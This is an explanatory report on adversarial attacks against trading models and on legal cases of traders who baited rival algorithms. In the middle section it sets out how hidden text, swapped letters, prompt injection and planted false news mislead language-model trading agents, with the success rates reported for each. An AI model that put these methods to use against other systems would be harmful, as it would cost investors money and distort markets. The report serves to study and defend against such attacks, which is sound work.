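The models under attack received one minute of data, with 100 snapshots of the order book per second, and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Goldblum and colleagues defined the price as the average of the ten best prices on each side, weighted by the number of shares waiting at each. In the order book shown earlier, which has only three prices per side, this average is about $10.020. If someone offers another 800 shares at $10.05, it rises to about $10.026, although nothing has traded and the best bid and ask have not changed. The models had to predict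 this average too, so a wrong forecast in the experiment could still be right about the price at which anyone could trade.

The attacker's problem is to

maximise L( f( SWA(x + δ) ), y ), where δ = p(a) and C(a) ≤ $100,000

Here x is the original series of snapshots, a is the list of orders the attacker places, and δ is the extra volume those orders add to each snapshot. SWA converts the snapshots into size-weighted average prices, f is the model's prediction, y is what the price actually did, and L measures how wrong the prediction is. C(a) is the total value of the attacker's orders.

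The function p is a simple simulation of how orders pass through the book. If the attacker offers 100 shares at $10.04 early in the minute, the simulation adds 100 shares at that price to every later snapshot until any trade takes place at $10.04. It then treats the order as filled and removes it. The data list prices by rank, and $10.04 may be the second-best ask in one snapshot and the best in the next, so the simulation must match ranks to actual prices in each snapshot. All other traders' orders stay as they were in the historical data, so nobody reacts to the attack.

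The attack starts with no orders and calculates how extra volume at each price and time would change the model's error. It then adjusts the orders in small steps, rounding to whole shares, until the prediction is wrong or the orders are worth more than $100,000.

### How much the predictions changed

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq data on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They attacked a linear model, a feed-forward neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM (a network that processes a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps). The table shows how often each model predicted correctly. The random orders were worth more than $2 million in each attack.

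| Share | Model | No attack | Random orders | Chosen orders | Average value of chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford | Feed-forward | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Feed-forward | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

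The attack overturned about 80% of the feed-forward network's correct predictions for Ford, using orders that made up only 0.4% of the volume in the order book. Results for General Electric were similar. However, the models were only slightly better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Goldblum and colleagues say this is normal for price forecasts, and even profitable models beat a simple baseline by only a few percentage points.

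Nvidia was much harder to attack than Ford because its shares cost about $180 rather than $9 and it traded about a fifth as much. This made one share a large unit, so rounding the calculated pattern to whole shares spoiled it.

This version of the attack is impossible in practice because the attacker would have to know the victim's model, the rest of the minute's order book and which way the price will move. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also used past data to compute "universal" perturbations, which are fixed sequences of orders that push a model towards one chosen prediction whatever the market is doing. To imitate an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model, they computed the orders on one model and used them against another.

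The following percentages count only predictions for Ford that were correct and differed from the one the attacker wanted. Orders computed on the feed-forward network changed 36% of these predictions to the attacker's choice for that network, 40% for the LSTM and 12% for the linear model. The LSTM had seemed the most resistant network under direct attack, but probably only because the method could not calculate useful changes from it. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that neural networks predict prices slightly better than linear models but are easier to mislead.

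Even at 40%, the attack failed more often than it worked. The models also shared training data and took the same average price as input, whereas a real attacker would have to guess both.

### Attacks on the data feed

The attacker in *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) has much more power. This attacker changes the prices that the victim's program receives, either by intercepting the data or through a dishonest or hacked broker. The attacker places no orders, so the real market stays the same, the attack has no trading costs, and no order can be filled by accident.

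Nehemya and colleagues computed a single pattern of price changes from 120 samples of data from three days in January 2018 and added it to data from the next six weeks without recalculating it. The changes averaged less than 0.03% of the share price, or about 4 cents on a $141 share. They were small compared with the price but less so compared with the moves the models had to predict, because a share that typically moves 1% in a day moves only about 0.1% in five minutes.

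The three models attacked were a feed-forward network, a convolutional network (which looks for local patterns) and a recurrent network with LSTM layers. Each used 25 minutes of prices and trading volumes to predict whether a share would rise or fall in the next five minutes. Their predictions were correct about two thirds of the time, which is surprisingly good given what Goldblum and colleagues say about profitable models.

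Half of the test samples came before a rise and half before a fall. With the pattern added, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size shifted this share by no more than two percentage points. The attack did worst in a week of February 2018 when the market dropped sharply, probably because the pattern came from calmer days.

A pattern computed on one model worked almost as well on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% for IBM and Apple. All three models had learned from the same data and used the same code to prepare it, which Nehemya and colleagues consider the likely reason the pattern transferred. The result is a warning to traders who use the same open-source program, but it is much weaker evidence of a risk to firms that develop their own.

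Changing a forecast doesn't always hurt the victim. *SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026) summarizes research the two did with a colleague, in which an attacker could slightly change the price of one share on one day. The researchers tried this on different days of a two-year simulation of a trading system with 38 shares and an LSTM forecaster. The system's final return fell in just over 60% of the cases. In the rest, the return stayed the same or rose, and the attacker could not know this in advance.

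### Sturdier models and their costs

Some models are easy to disrupt because of how they encode the order book. A common format lists the best prices in order, with the volume at each. Suppose the three lowest asks are 200 shares at $10.03, 800 at $10.05 and 500 at $10.08, and a trader then offers one share at $10.04. The second volume in the list drops from 800 to 1, and the third rises from 500 to 800. A model that relies on the second volume behaving as it did in its training data now receives a very different input, although the market has hardly changed.

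Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, using data on five shares from the Helsinki exchange. They filled empty prices behind the best bid and ask with orders of the smallest allowed size, an attack that required no knowledge of the models. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 51.4% for DeepLOB, a network designed for the list format, and from 70.7% to 57.8% for an LSTM.

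They then tried a format with a fixed place for every possible price near the midpoint, including prices with no orders. An extra share at $10.04 changes only one number, from 0 to 1. In another version, each number is the total volume between the midpoint and that price. With these running totals, the LSTM's accuracy was 77.5% with or without the tiny orders, which was higher than with the earlier format.

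However, this test used an attack that exploits the old format. Wu and colleagues did not search for orders that would disrupt the new formats, and such orders may well exist. Goldblum and colleagues added volume only at prices already in the list, so no entry changed position, and they still overturned many predictions.

A more general defence is adversarial training, in which developers add perturbed examples with the correct answers to the training data. Nehemya and colleagues found that when 40% of the retraining examples were perturbed, the attack still produced the intended prediction about 70% of the time. Accuracy on normal data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

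*Targeted Manipulation* (2025), which concerns attacks on financial forecasts, cites research by Rathore and others in which adversarial training did work for models that classify time series. Losing accuracy in exchange for robustness may do more harm in finance because the useful signal in price data is so weak. A model that recognises stop signs can still be useful after losing some accuracy, but a price forecaster that loses a few percentage points may be worthless.

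Nehemya and colleagues also trained two programs to detect altered data. Both learned from examples of the pattern they had to find, which no real defender would have. One failed to detect the pattern, and the other raised too many false alarms. A simpler defence is to buy price data from several brokers and compare it. This would expose a change to one feed, but it costs money, and fast data often differ slightly between brokers even without tampering. It also would not detect an attacker who uses real orders, because those appear in every feed.

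Research on defences lags well behind research on attacks. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) notes that work on attacking price forecasts and transaction records has not yet included effective detection or defence, and that it remains unclear how well attacks transfer between models. Researchers are also only beginning to test attacks on time-series foundation models, which are large forecasting models meant for many kinds of data. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) proposes a test in which the attacker tries to shift or rescale a forecast by a chosen amount.

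### False news and altered text

Some trading programs also read news and social media. On April 23, 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, report that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Prices soon recovered. It is unclear how much of the selling came from programs that read the tweet, since people read it too, and other algorithms may have sold only because prices were falling.

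Unlike false news, which can mislead anyone, an adversarial change to a text is meant to mislead only the program, without a human reader noticing anything wrong. In a study described by the University of Illinois (2022), the attacker retweeted real messages about companies with one important word replaced by another of similar meaning, such as "exercised" in place of "filled". The targeted models predicted share prices from tweets and market data, and were tested on 88 shares from 2014 to 2016. According to IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, the attack cost a simulated portfolio a further $3,200 and left it with $3,800. The portfolio was already losing money without the attack, and the academic models were probably not used directly in trading.

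Attacks on newer language models also often succeed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a success rate of 93.4% with natural-sounding text. But a model that misjudges a sentence may still make the same trade, so studies that trace the error through a whole trading system are more informative.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a system that traded ten large US shares using price forecasts and the tone of news headlines. In a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, it earned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version without news. They then altered the headlines about one company on one day, and repeated this for every company and day with news.

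One attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. The language model, FinBERT, failed to match 99% of the headlines to the right company. The trading system's final return fell by 3.7 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case, though in one case it rose by 4.6. The other attack added negative words that a web page hides from readers but a program still receives. This reversed the model's classification of 66% of the headlines and lowered the return by 3.2 percentage points on average.

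These losses seem too large to be typical. News about all ten companies over 14 months added only 11.3 points to the return, yet losing one company's headlines for one day lowered it by about a third as much on average. Rizvani and colleagues explain that changing one trade affects how much money the system has for later ones. If so, the size of the loss depends heavily on the system and period tested.

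The same attacks had very different effects on other language models. The table shows four of the ten they tested.

| Model | Headlines matched to the right company, before and after the letter swap | Headlines whose tone the hidden words reversed | Return without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90.0%, 0.9% | 65.6% | 19.2% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9%, 11.2% | 85.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5%, 50.0% | 43.0% | 15.8% |
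| o3 | 96.7%, 88.4% | 40.0% | 16.8% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was the hardest to mislead, but it earned less than the specialised financial models when there was no attack. The average letter-swap attack changed the final return by 3.9 points with FinLLaMA and 0.5 with o3. Switching to o3 would have lowered the return by 2.7 points without an attack, so it would have been worthwhile only if an attack was very likely. One simulated period is also too little to establish that o3 is less profitable.

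A filter that restores the original letters is a defence that needs fewer resources. Rizvani and colleagues wrote one that undid their letter swap every time, in less than a tenth of a second per headline. But it works only for characters on its list, and attackers can find others. Three of the four popular web-scraping tools they examined passed hidden text on to the model, and none standardised the letters.

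Wang and Saxena studied attacks that use a false report written in ordinary language, which filters can't help against. Their attacker could only post in public. The target was a trading agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The agent received market data and news about one of 15 US shares and decided whether to buy, sell or hold.

False information changed the trading agent's decision in 62% of runs, while prompt injection, which tries to give the model new instructions, succeeded in only 14%. Without any added text, the decision did not change in any of 150 runs. Two short reports of scandals involving company executives succeeded in every run for all 15 shares. Signs of credibility mattered more than the claim itself, since removing a named source or a note of urgency could reduce a report's success rate from 100% to zero.

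Stronger models resisted vague or technical-sounding items but not concrete false claims, which still changed GPT-4o's decision 93% of the time. GPT-5 did no better. This behavior is partly appropriate, since a trader told to act on news should react to a report that a chief executive has been arrested, but the agent fails to check whether the report is true.

Other attacks have been less successful. Wang and Saxena report that *AutoRedTrader* (2026), which uses the victim's responses to refine its false stories, succeeded in about 27% of attempts on bitcoin data.

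Wang and Saxena also tried teams of several models. 74% of attacks still worked when the models debated as equals, but only 9% did when they reported to one model that made the decision. Such a team might also ignore important true news, which would be another drawback of robustness. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend judging any defence partly by how often it rejects genuine reports.

### Could an attacker make money?

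Most of these experiments measured the victim's errors or losses. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) also measured the attacker's profit and found that the attacker lost money. Miot simulated a market with 40 investors and a market maker who adjusted prices to the balance of buy and sell orders. The attacker trained a simple forecasting model on the public order book, calculated which changes to the book would mislead that model, and placed small orders to make those changes, hoping to mislead the market maker too.

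The attack cut the market maker's average profit of about 177,000 by 33%. But a trader who placed the same kind of orders at random cut it by 29%, so choosing the orders carefully added little. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while the investors' average loss fell from about 4,000 to 2,000.

| Study | What the attacker must control | Attacker's own result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Orders on the exchange | Average cost below $1 before fees; profit not measured |
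| Miot | Orders on the exchange | Average loss of about 50,000 |
| Nehemya and colleagues | The victim's price feed | Not measured |
| Rizvani and colleagues | The text of a headline before it reaches the victim | Not measured |
| Wang and Saxena | A public social-media account | Not measured |

Goldblum and colleagues report a low cost for the attack, but to profit from it, the attacker also has to trade and hope that the victim moves the price. If Ford's spread is one cent, buying and then selling with market orders makes money only if the price rises by more than a cent, or over 0.1% of Ford's price at the time. A changed forecast may not lead the victim to trade, and one firm's trade may not move the price of a heavily traded share that far. An ordinary spoofer needs no model of the victim, so the extra effort is worthwhile only if the calculated orders work much better or are much harder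 to detect.

Delays are another problem for attackers. Nehemya and colleagues suspect that attacks with real orders work only for shares with little trading, because the order book may have changed completely by the time the orders arrive. Goldblum and colleagues had more success with the heavily traded shares, but their simulation places orders without delay, so it doesn't show whether the attacks would still work with one.

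An attacker who controls a price feed avoids these difficulties but has to have inside access or hack the feed. The victim also has to be large enough to move the price. Altering headlines is slightly easier, since a dishonest editor could do it at the source. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news would cause an AI system to make a wrong trade. Sixteen said that data vendors prepare the news for trading models, so the success of such an attack would depend heavily on how carefully vendors clean it.

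Planting false news requires the least access and is the most likely to be profitable. Someone could short a company's shares and then post a false report about it. But the agents in Wang and Saxena's experiment traded only about $16,000 each, so an attacker would need many of them to react to the same post at about the same time. This may become easier as brokers such as Robinhood let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. However, a first wave of selling might not spread to agents based on other models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), three newer language models responded differently to the same price changes.

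False news has moved real markets. Besides the Associated Press tweet, Rizvani and colleagues mention a fake press release about the technology company Emulex, which led to a securities fraud case. None of these studies documents a calculated perturbation of orders, prices or text in live trading, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, since the orders would look ordinary and a slightly wrong price would look like a data error. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that regulators compare price data from many brokers after unexplained market moves. Regulators have more time for this than a trading firm, which must decide within a fraction of a second whether to trust a price.

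## Cases of traders who baited other firms' algorithms

Traders have exploited rival algorithms in live markets by watching how a program reacted, working out its rule, and then placing orders or making trades that led it to act against its owner's interest. They did this without calculating any perturbations. Authorities in Norway, Britain and the United States have treated such conduct as manipulation or fraud, but have had mixed success in court.

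### Two day traders and Timber Hill

Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers, used a computer program to make markets in several little-traded shares on the Oslo exchange. In the winter of 2007–2008, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other, Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen, each noticed a weakness in how the program set prices. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the program raised both its bid and its ask after anyone bought from it, and lowered both after anyone sold to it, no matter how few shares were traded.

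Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program bids 99 kroner and asks 101, trades up to 1,000 shares at a time, and moves both prices by half a krone after each trade.

1. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 101. The program now bids 99.50 and asks 101.50.
2. The trader buys ten shares at a time, six times in a row, at prices that climb from 101.50 to 104. The program's bid is now 102.50.
3. The trader sells 1,000 shares at 102.50. The bid drops to 102, and the trader sells the other 60 shares at that price.

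The trader has paid 107,165 kroner and received 108,620, a profit of 1,455. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares, the six small purchases would have raised its bid by only 0.03 kroner, and the trader would have lost about 1.50 kroner a share. Ten shares moved Timber Hill's prices as far as 1,000 did, which is an extreme case of the concave price impact described earlier.

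The two men also did the reverse, selling first and buying back more cheaply. They had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else's trade broke the pattern. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances and Larsen with 30. Before brokerage fees, Veiby gained 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442, an average of about 5,500 kroner (roughly $1,000) per instance, though they sometimes lost money.

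Larsen told a newspaper that the system was easy to figure out. Information Age quoted him as saying, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." An agent that learns by trial and error could probably find such a weakness too, because the program always responded immediately and in the same way.

The trades set off alarms in the exchange's surveillance system, and on March 14, 2008, the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken* ("the robot case"), says the exchange examined well over 100 suspicious episodes. The police arrested both men, who faced up to six years in jail (Finextra, *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*). In October 2010 an Oslo court gave suspended sentences of 120 days to Veiby and 90 days to Larsen, and ordered them to give up most of their gains. An appeal court acquitted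 them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and on May 2, 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades gave misleading signals and produced an artificial price. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, explained that ordinary speculators try to profit from price swings, whereas these two had bought shares to create one. The artificial price lasted only minutes, but the European Union's Court of Justice had already ruled that an artificial price needs no minimum duration. In that earlier case, a trader had established an artificially low price for one second, bought 4,350 shares at it and gained almost 10%.

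The majority acquitted because Norwegian courts may decline to punish conduct that fits a law's wording but legislators did not mean to make a crime. Webster noted that the expert witnesses considered the practice generally accepted, that the traders had acted openly and with small sums, and that they had given no false information. The traders also usually bought only part of what Timber Hill was offering, so in the experts' view others had no reason to think the share was too cheap. Webster reached this conclusion with some doubt.

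### Paul Walter's bids

Paul Walter traded Dutch government bonds for Bank of America Merrill Lynch on BrokerTec, an electronic platform for dealers. Some other dealers used algorithms that raised their bids to follow the best bid. In July and August 2014, Walter repeatedly entered a series of bids, each of which became the best on the platform. Once the algorithms had raised their bids in response, he sold to them and cancelled his own bid.

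For example, if Walter raised the best bid from 100.00 to 100.05 and then sold at the new price, he would receive €500 more for every €1 million of bonds. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) counted eleven such occasions and one other, presumably the same scheme with offers instead of bids. The twelve made €22,000 for his trading book, according to The TRADE. The FCA fined him £60,090 (*Final Notice*, 2017).

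The law at the time prohibited orders that "give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading impression" of supply, demand or price, as quoted in the decision in *7722656 Canada INC formerly Swift Trade and Peter Beck*. Because that wording concerns an order's effect and does not mention the trader's intent, the FCA could fine Walter without finding that he meant to mislead anyone. The FCA's earlier *Warning Notice Statement 17/1*, about an unnamed bond trader, alleged on the same facts that the trader had abused the market deliberately. The FCA eventually found Walter only negligent for failing to realise what he was doing, according to McFarlane, in *FCA fines former BAML bond trader for spoofing*.

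### Igor Oystacher's large orders

Igor Oystacher, a Chicago futures trader, placed his orders by hand. The CFTC alleged that he placed large orders near the best price, intending to cancel them, and that these orders at least doubled the number of contracts waiting there. Orders of that size at the best price would tilt the volume imbalance that many algorithms use to predict prices.

The complaint, which Themis Trading quoted on its blog, described the aim as creating a false impression of "book pressure" so that "other market participants" would place orders. Those participants could include people as well as programs, so it is less certain than in the Norwegian case that the victims were machines. Finance Magnates' *Trader Fined $2.5m for Spoofing and Engaging in Deceptive Spoofing Scheme* reports that the conduct occurred on at least 51 trading days between December 2011 and January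 2014, in futures on shares, copper, crude oil, natural gas and market volatility.

Clifford Chance's *US court determines that circumstantial evidence can prove manual spoofing* (2016) explains that in August 2016 the court rejected Oystacher's argument that the US ban on spoofing was unconstitutionally vague. Four months later, he and his firm, 3Red Trading, settled. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016) announced a $2.5 million penalty and a finding that he had never intended to fill the orders. Oystacher and 3Red also accepted an independent monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *CFTC, Chicago trading firm reach $2.5 million 'spoofing' deal* (2016). Because they settled, the court never had to decide whether it mattered if people or algorithms had read the false orders.

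### A trap for cryptocurrency bots

The case of brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno involved far more money. They exploited bots on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions) that adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds. The bots looked for other people's pending purchases to sandwich, buying just before them and selling just after.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the brothers' scheme, which took place in April 2023. The brothers ran a validator, a computer that helps decide which block comes next. Validators often use software called MEV-Boost to get ready-made blocks from specialist builders. A relay sends the validator a summary of the block, called the header, and releases the contents after the validator has signed the header.

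1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions that the bots' rules would treat as worth sandwiching.
2. The bots built their trades around the bait, and these trades went into a block.
3. The brothers' validator signed the header with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents.
4. The brothers put their own transactions into the block, so the bots had bought tokens but could not complete the profitable half of the sandwich.

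In an example prosecutors showed at trial, a bot traded $2.3 million of a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25. The brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

A grand jury indicted them in May 2024 for wire fraud and related crimes, and the trial jury deadlocked in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of all charges and ordered the case closed, so there will be no retrial.

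Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood that could influence its recipient. The only false data were the two zeros, and Clarke found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. She also found no misrepresentation in the transactions themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the brothers had not placed them "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Clarke did not decide whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke some other law.

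### Can a machine be deceived?

At the trial, the brothers' lawyers argued that validators are just code and that code cannot "pose" as honest or dishonest, according to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*. A similar argument applies to the victims. Deceiving someone normally means giving them a false belief, and a simple trading program has no beliefs. Timber Hill built a program that raised its prices after any purchase. The program did this when Larsen bought, and nobody at the firm had heard anything untrue.

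If courts fully accepted this argument, spoofing would be legal whenever only algorithms were reading the order book, so the ban would rarely apply on a heavily automated exchange.

One reply is that the trader misleads the algorithm's owner through the algorithm. A dealer whose algorithm follows the best bid assumes that the bidder wants to buy, and a false bid exploits that assumption whether the dealer watches the screen or uses a program. The FCA seems to have seen the Walter case this way. In announcing the fine, it wrote that other market participants "who were tracking his quotes with algorithms" had followed him, which implies that he misled the firms and that the algorithms were their tools.

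This is less convincing for Timber Hill. Its program treated a purchase of ten shares as the same sign of demand as a purchase of 1,000, and the firm was responsible for that mistake. An employee watching the trades might well have noticed. The expert witnesses said that any rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand it and adjust.

The Norwegian judges avoided the problem by asking what the trades signalled to the market, regardless of who was reading them. The purchases falsely suggested interest in the shares. Webster conceded that an expert might have seen through them, but thought it took a trained eye, partly because nobody could tell that one person was behind all the trades.

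A US appeals court reasoned similarly about two other traders, Chanu and Vorley, who had spoofed by hand. In a passage quoted in RRBDLaw's *Securities Industry Commentator*, the court said that placing an order signals an intent to buy or sell, so a trader who hides a plan to cancel it tells a "half-truth". By that reasoning, the order itself is false even if only a program reads it.

However, an order carries that meaning only if the market's rules or customs give it one. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The brothers' bait resembled a spoof because they did not want the transactions to go through as they appeared. A futures trader who did the same on a regulated exchange might well have been convicted. The victims can be programs in both cases, so the difference lies in the market.

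Clarke compared the case with Avraham Eisenberg's. Eisenberg manipulated the price of a cryptocurrency token and borrowed over $100 million from an automated lending platform against the resulting gains. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation, but the trial judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). There too, prosecutors had failed to prove that he made a material misrepresentation to the platform.

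Despite these acquittals, Clarke's reasoning suggests that a machine can be defrauded. She asked whether the false fields had changed the behaviour of the recipient, which was a program. If the relay had relied on the false data, the prosecution would have had a stronger case.

### Exploiting a bad algorithm or manipulating a market

If Timber Hill's program had simply offered its shares too cheaply, buying them would have been ordinary trading. Anticipating its next price would normally have been lawful too, like the order anticipation described earlier. The Norwegian majority thought the day traders' conduct was related to this, since much of trading is predicting how others will behave and adapting to it.

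But the day traders also caused the price changes they predicted. Their small purchases fail Perdue's test of economic purpose, because buying ten shares at ever higher prices made sense only as a way to raise Timber Hill's bid. Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, used a similar test. Norwegian law had long tolerated some trades that affect prices, such as a company buying back its own shares, but those had a purpose beyond profiting from the price change. Tønder found no such purpose here. On this point the dissent is more persuasive than the majority, which admitted it could not identify a worthy purpose.

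The majority had a better argument about harm. A trader who fools one program takes money from its owner, but manipulation law exists mainly to protect everyone who relies on the price. Knudsen (2012), who had argued the case for the prosecution, asked in *Robotsaken*, a set of slides from a talk a month after the ruling, whether the case was really about "counterparty manipulation" and answered that it was about manipulating the market. The evidence of wider harm was thin. Nobody proved a loss to anyone except Timber Hill. However, the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and the swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives.

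Walter's bids are easier to classify as market manipulation than the Peraire-Bueno scheme is. The bids showed false demand to every dealer on the platform, and a dealer without an algorithm could have believed them too. The Peraire-Bueno scheme's bait transactions targeted bots that were looking for transactions of that kind, and the reported losses fell on the bots' owners.

### How much blame the owner deserves

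Webster suggested that a firm may knowingly choose a cheap, imperfect program because fixing it would cost more than occasionally losing to a clever opponent. If so, the loss is a business expense, and criminal law should not readily be used to stop other investors from adapting to the program. Timber Hill may plausibly have made this choice, since the two traders took about 400,000 kroner (some $75,000) from it over four months, a small sum for an international market maker.

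The traders also argued that they had only taken advantage of a bad trader, which is not a crime. Tønder answered that a human who traded so badly would soon notice the losses and stop, while the program repeated the mistake for months, producing artificial prices each time. This is a good reason not to treat the program like a human trader, but it also counts against Timber Hill, which was in the best position to fix the program. Tønder thought the traders should have reported the flaw to the regulator.

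The owner's carelessness is a good reason to limit its compensation, but a weaker defence for the trader, since other people also see the artificial price and had no say in how the program worked. A firm that saves money by leaving such a flaw in place shifts some of the losses onto them, so regulators could reasonably hold both the firm and the trader responsible.

Knudsen asked in the same slides whether traders were now free to manipulate a market if the other party was a robot. The ruling did not give traders that general freedom, because the majority had weighed the facts of one case, including the small sums and the limited potential for harm. A larger scheme might have ended in a conviction.

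The owners of the Ethereum bots attracted even less sympathy than Timber Hill. The brothers' lawyers stressed in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) that the alleged victims had programmed their bots to make sandwich trades. Arnold & Porter's *When Crypto Bots Lose at Their Own Game* (2024) cites an estimate that front-running bots had made at least $1 billion by October 2022, at the expense of retail investors. But Clarke acquitted the brothers because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, and whether a statement is false does not depend on the victim's conduct.

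## How manipulation law proves intent

In most US manipulation cases, though not that of the Peraire-Bueno brothers, the hardest thing to prove is the trader's guilty state of mind, which lawyers call "scienter". Some laws require intent, others require only recklessness, and European civil rules mostly require neither. In the known cases against people who used algorithms, the best evidence of intent came from their requests to programmers and their messages to colleagues.

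### What the law requires

The US Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, bans spoofing and defines it as placing a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before it trades. In 2013 guidance, the CFTC said that recklessness is not enough to break this rule, and that a trader who cancels the rest of a partly filled order in good faith is not spoofing. The intent to cancel must exist when the trader places the order. Prosecutors don't have to show that the price moved.

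The CFTC also has a broader anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, which prohibits manipulative and deceptive schemes and applies to reckless as well as intentional conduct. To count as reckless, conduct must depart so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's own Rule 575 requires intent for spoofing but also prohibits messages sent with "reckless disregard" for their effect on orderly trading (quoted in Starkweather and Nelken, *Artificial Intent*, 2019).

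Shares come under the Securities Exchange Act, which does not mention spoofing. Section 9(a)(2) prohibits a series of transactions that creates active trading or moves the price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Section 10(b) bans manipulative and deceptive devices in general, and most courts hold that recklessness is enough.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, defines manipulation mainly by its effect. An order breaks the rules if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A trader can escape liability by showing that the order had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice, but regulators have accepted very few practices. Intent still matters in part, since the European Commission's list of manipulative practices describes spoof orders as ones that the trader does not intend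 to execute. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU. Paul Walter, the bond trader whom the FCA found only negligent, was trading under an older British rule with similar wording.

| Law | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US futures: spoofing ban | A bid or offer | Intent to cancel before execution |
| US futures: Rule 180.1 | A manipulative or deceptive scheme | Intent or recklessness |
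| US securities: section 9(a)(2) | Transactions that create active trading or move the price | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| US securities: section 10(b) | A manipulative or deceptive device | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness |
| EU and UK: civil rules on orders and trades | A false or misleading signal, or an artificial price | None stated |
| EU: criminal directive | Serious cases of manipulation | Intent |
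| UK: Financial Services Act 2012 | Creating a false or misleading impression | Intent to create the impression, plus a further guilty purpose or knowledge |

The EU directive sets only minimum rules, so criminal law still differs between member states. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, considers the EU's system of liability and enforcement too fragmented to deter misconduct by AI traders.

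### Michael Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia was the first trader whom US prosecutors charged with spoofing. In 2011 he had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two programs for trading futures, and in about ten weeks they made him $1.4 million. The appeal ruling by Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes one cycle of trades in copper:

1. The program offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. It then placed large bids at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, and somebody bought the five contracts.
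2. The program bid for five contracts at $3.2750. It then offered a total of 184 contracts at $3.2770 and $3.2765, and somebody sold it the five.
3. It cancelled the large orders.

A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the cycle earned $62.50. It took about two thirds of a second, and the programs repeated it tens of thousands of times.

Coscia argued that the large orders were real because anyone could have traded with them. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he meant to cancel them from the start. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. Park also said that the programs cancelled the large orders when part of one traded, when the small order had traded in full, or after a set time, usually milliseconds.

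Coscia objected that lawful orders can have cancellation rules too. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless the exchange can fill all of it at once. Ripple answered that a trader who places such an order wants the trade if the condition is met, whereas Coscia always meant to cancel. The program's three cancellation rules support this. It withdrew the decoy once the small order traded, because the decoy was no longer needed. It also withdrew the rest of the decoy if part of it traded, and all of it if neither order traded within a set time.

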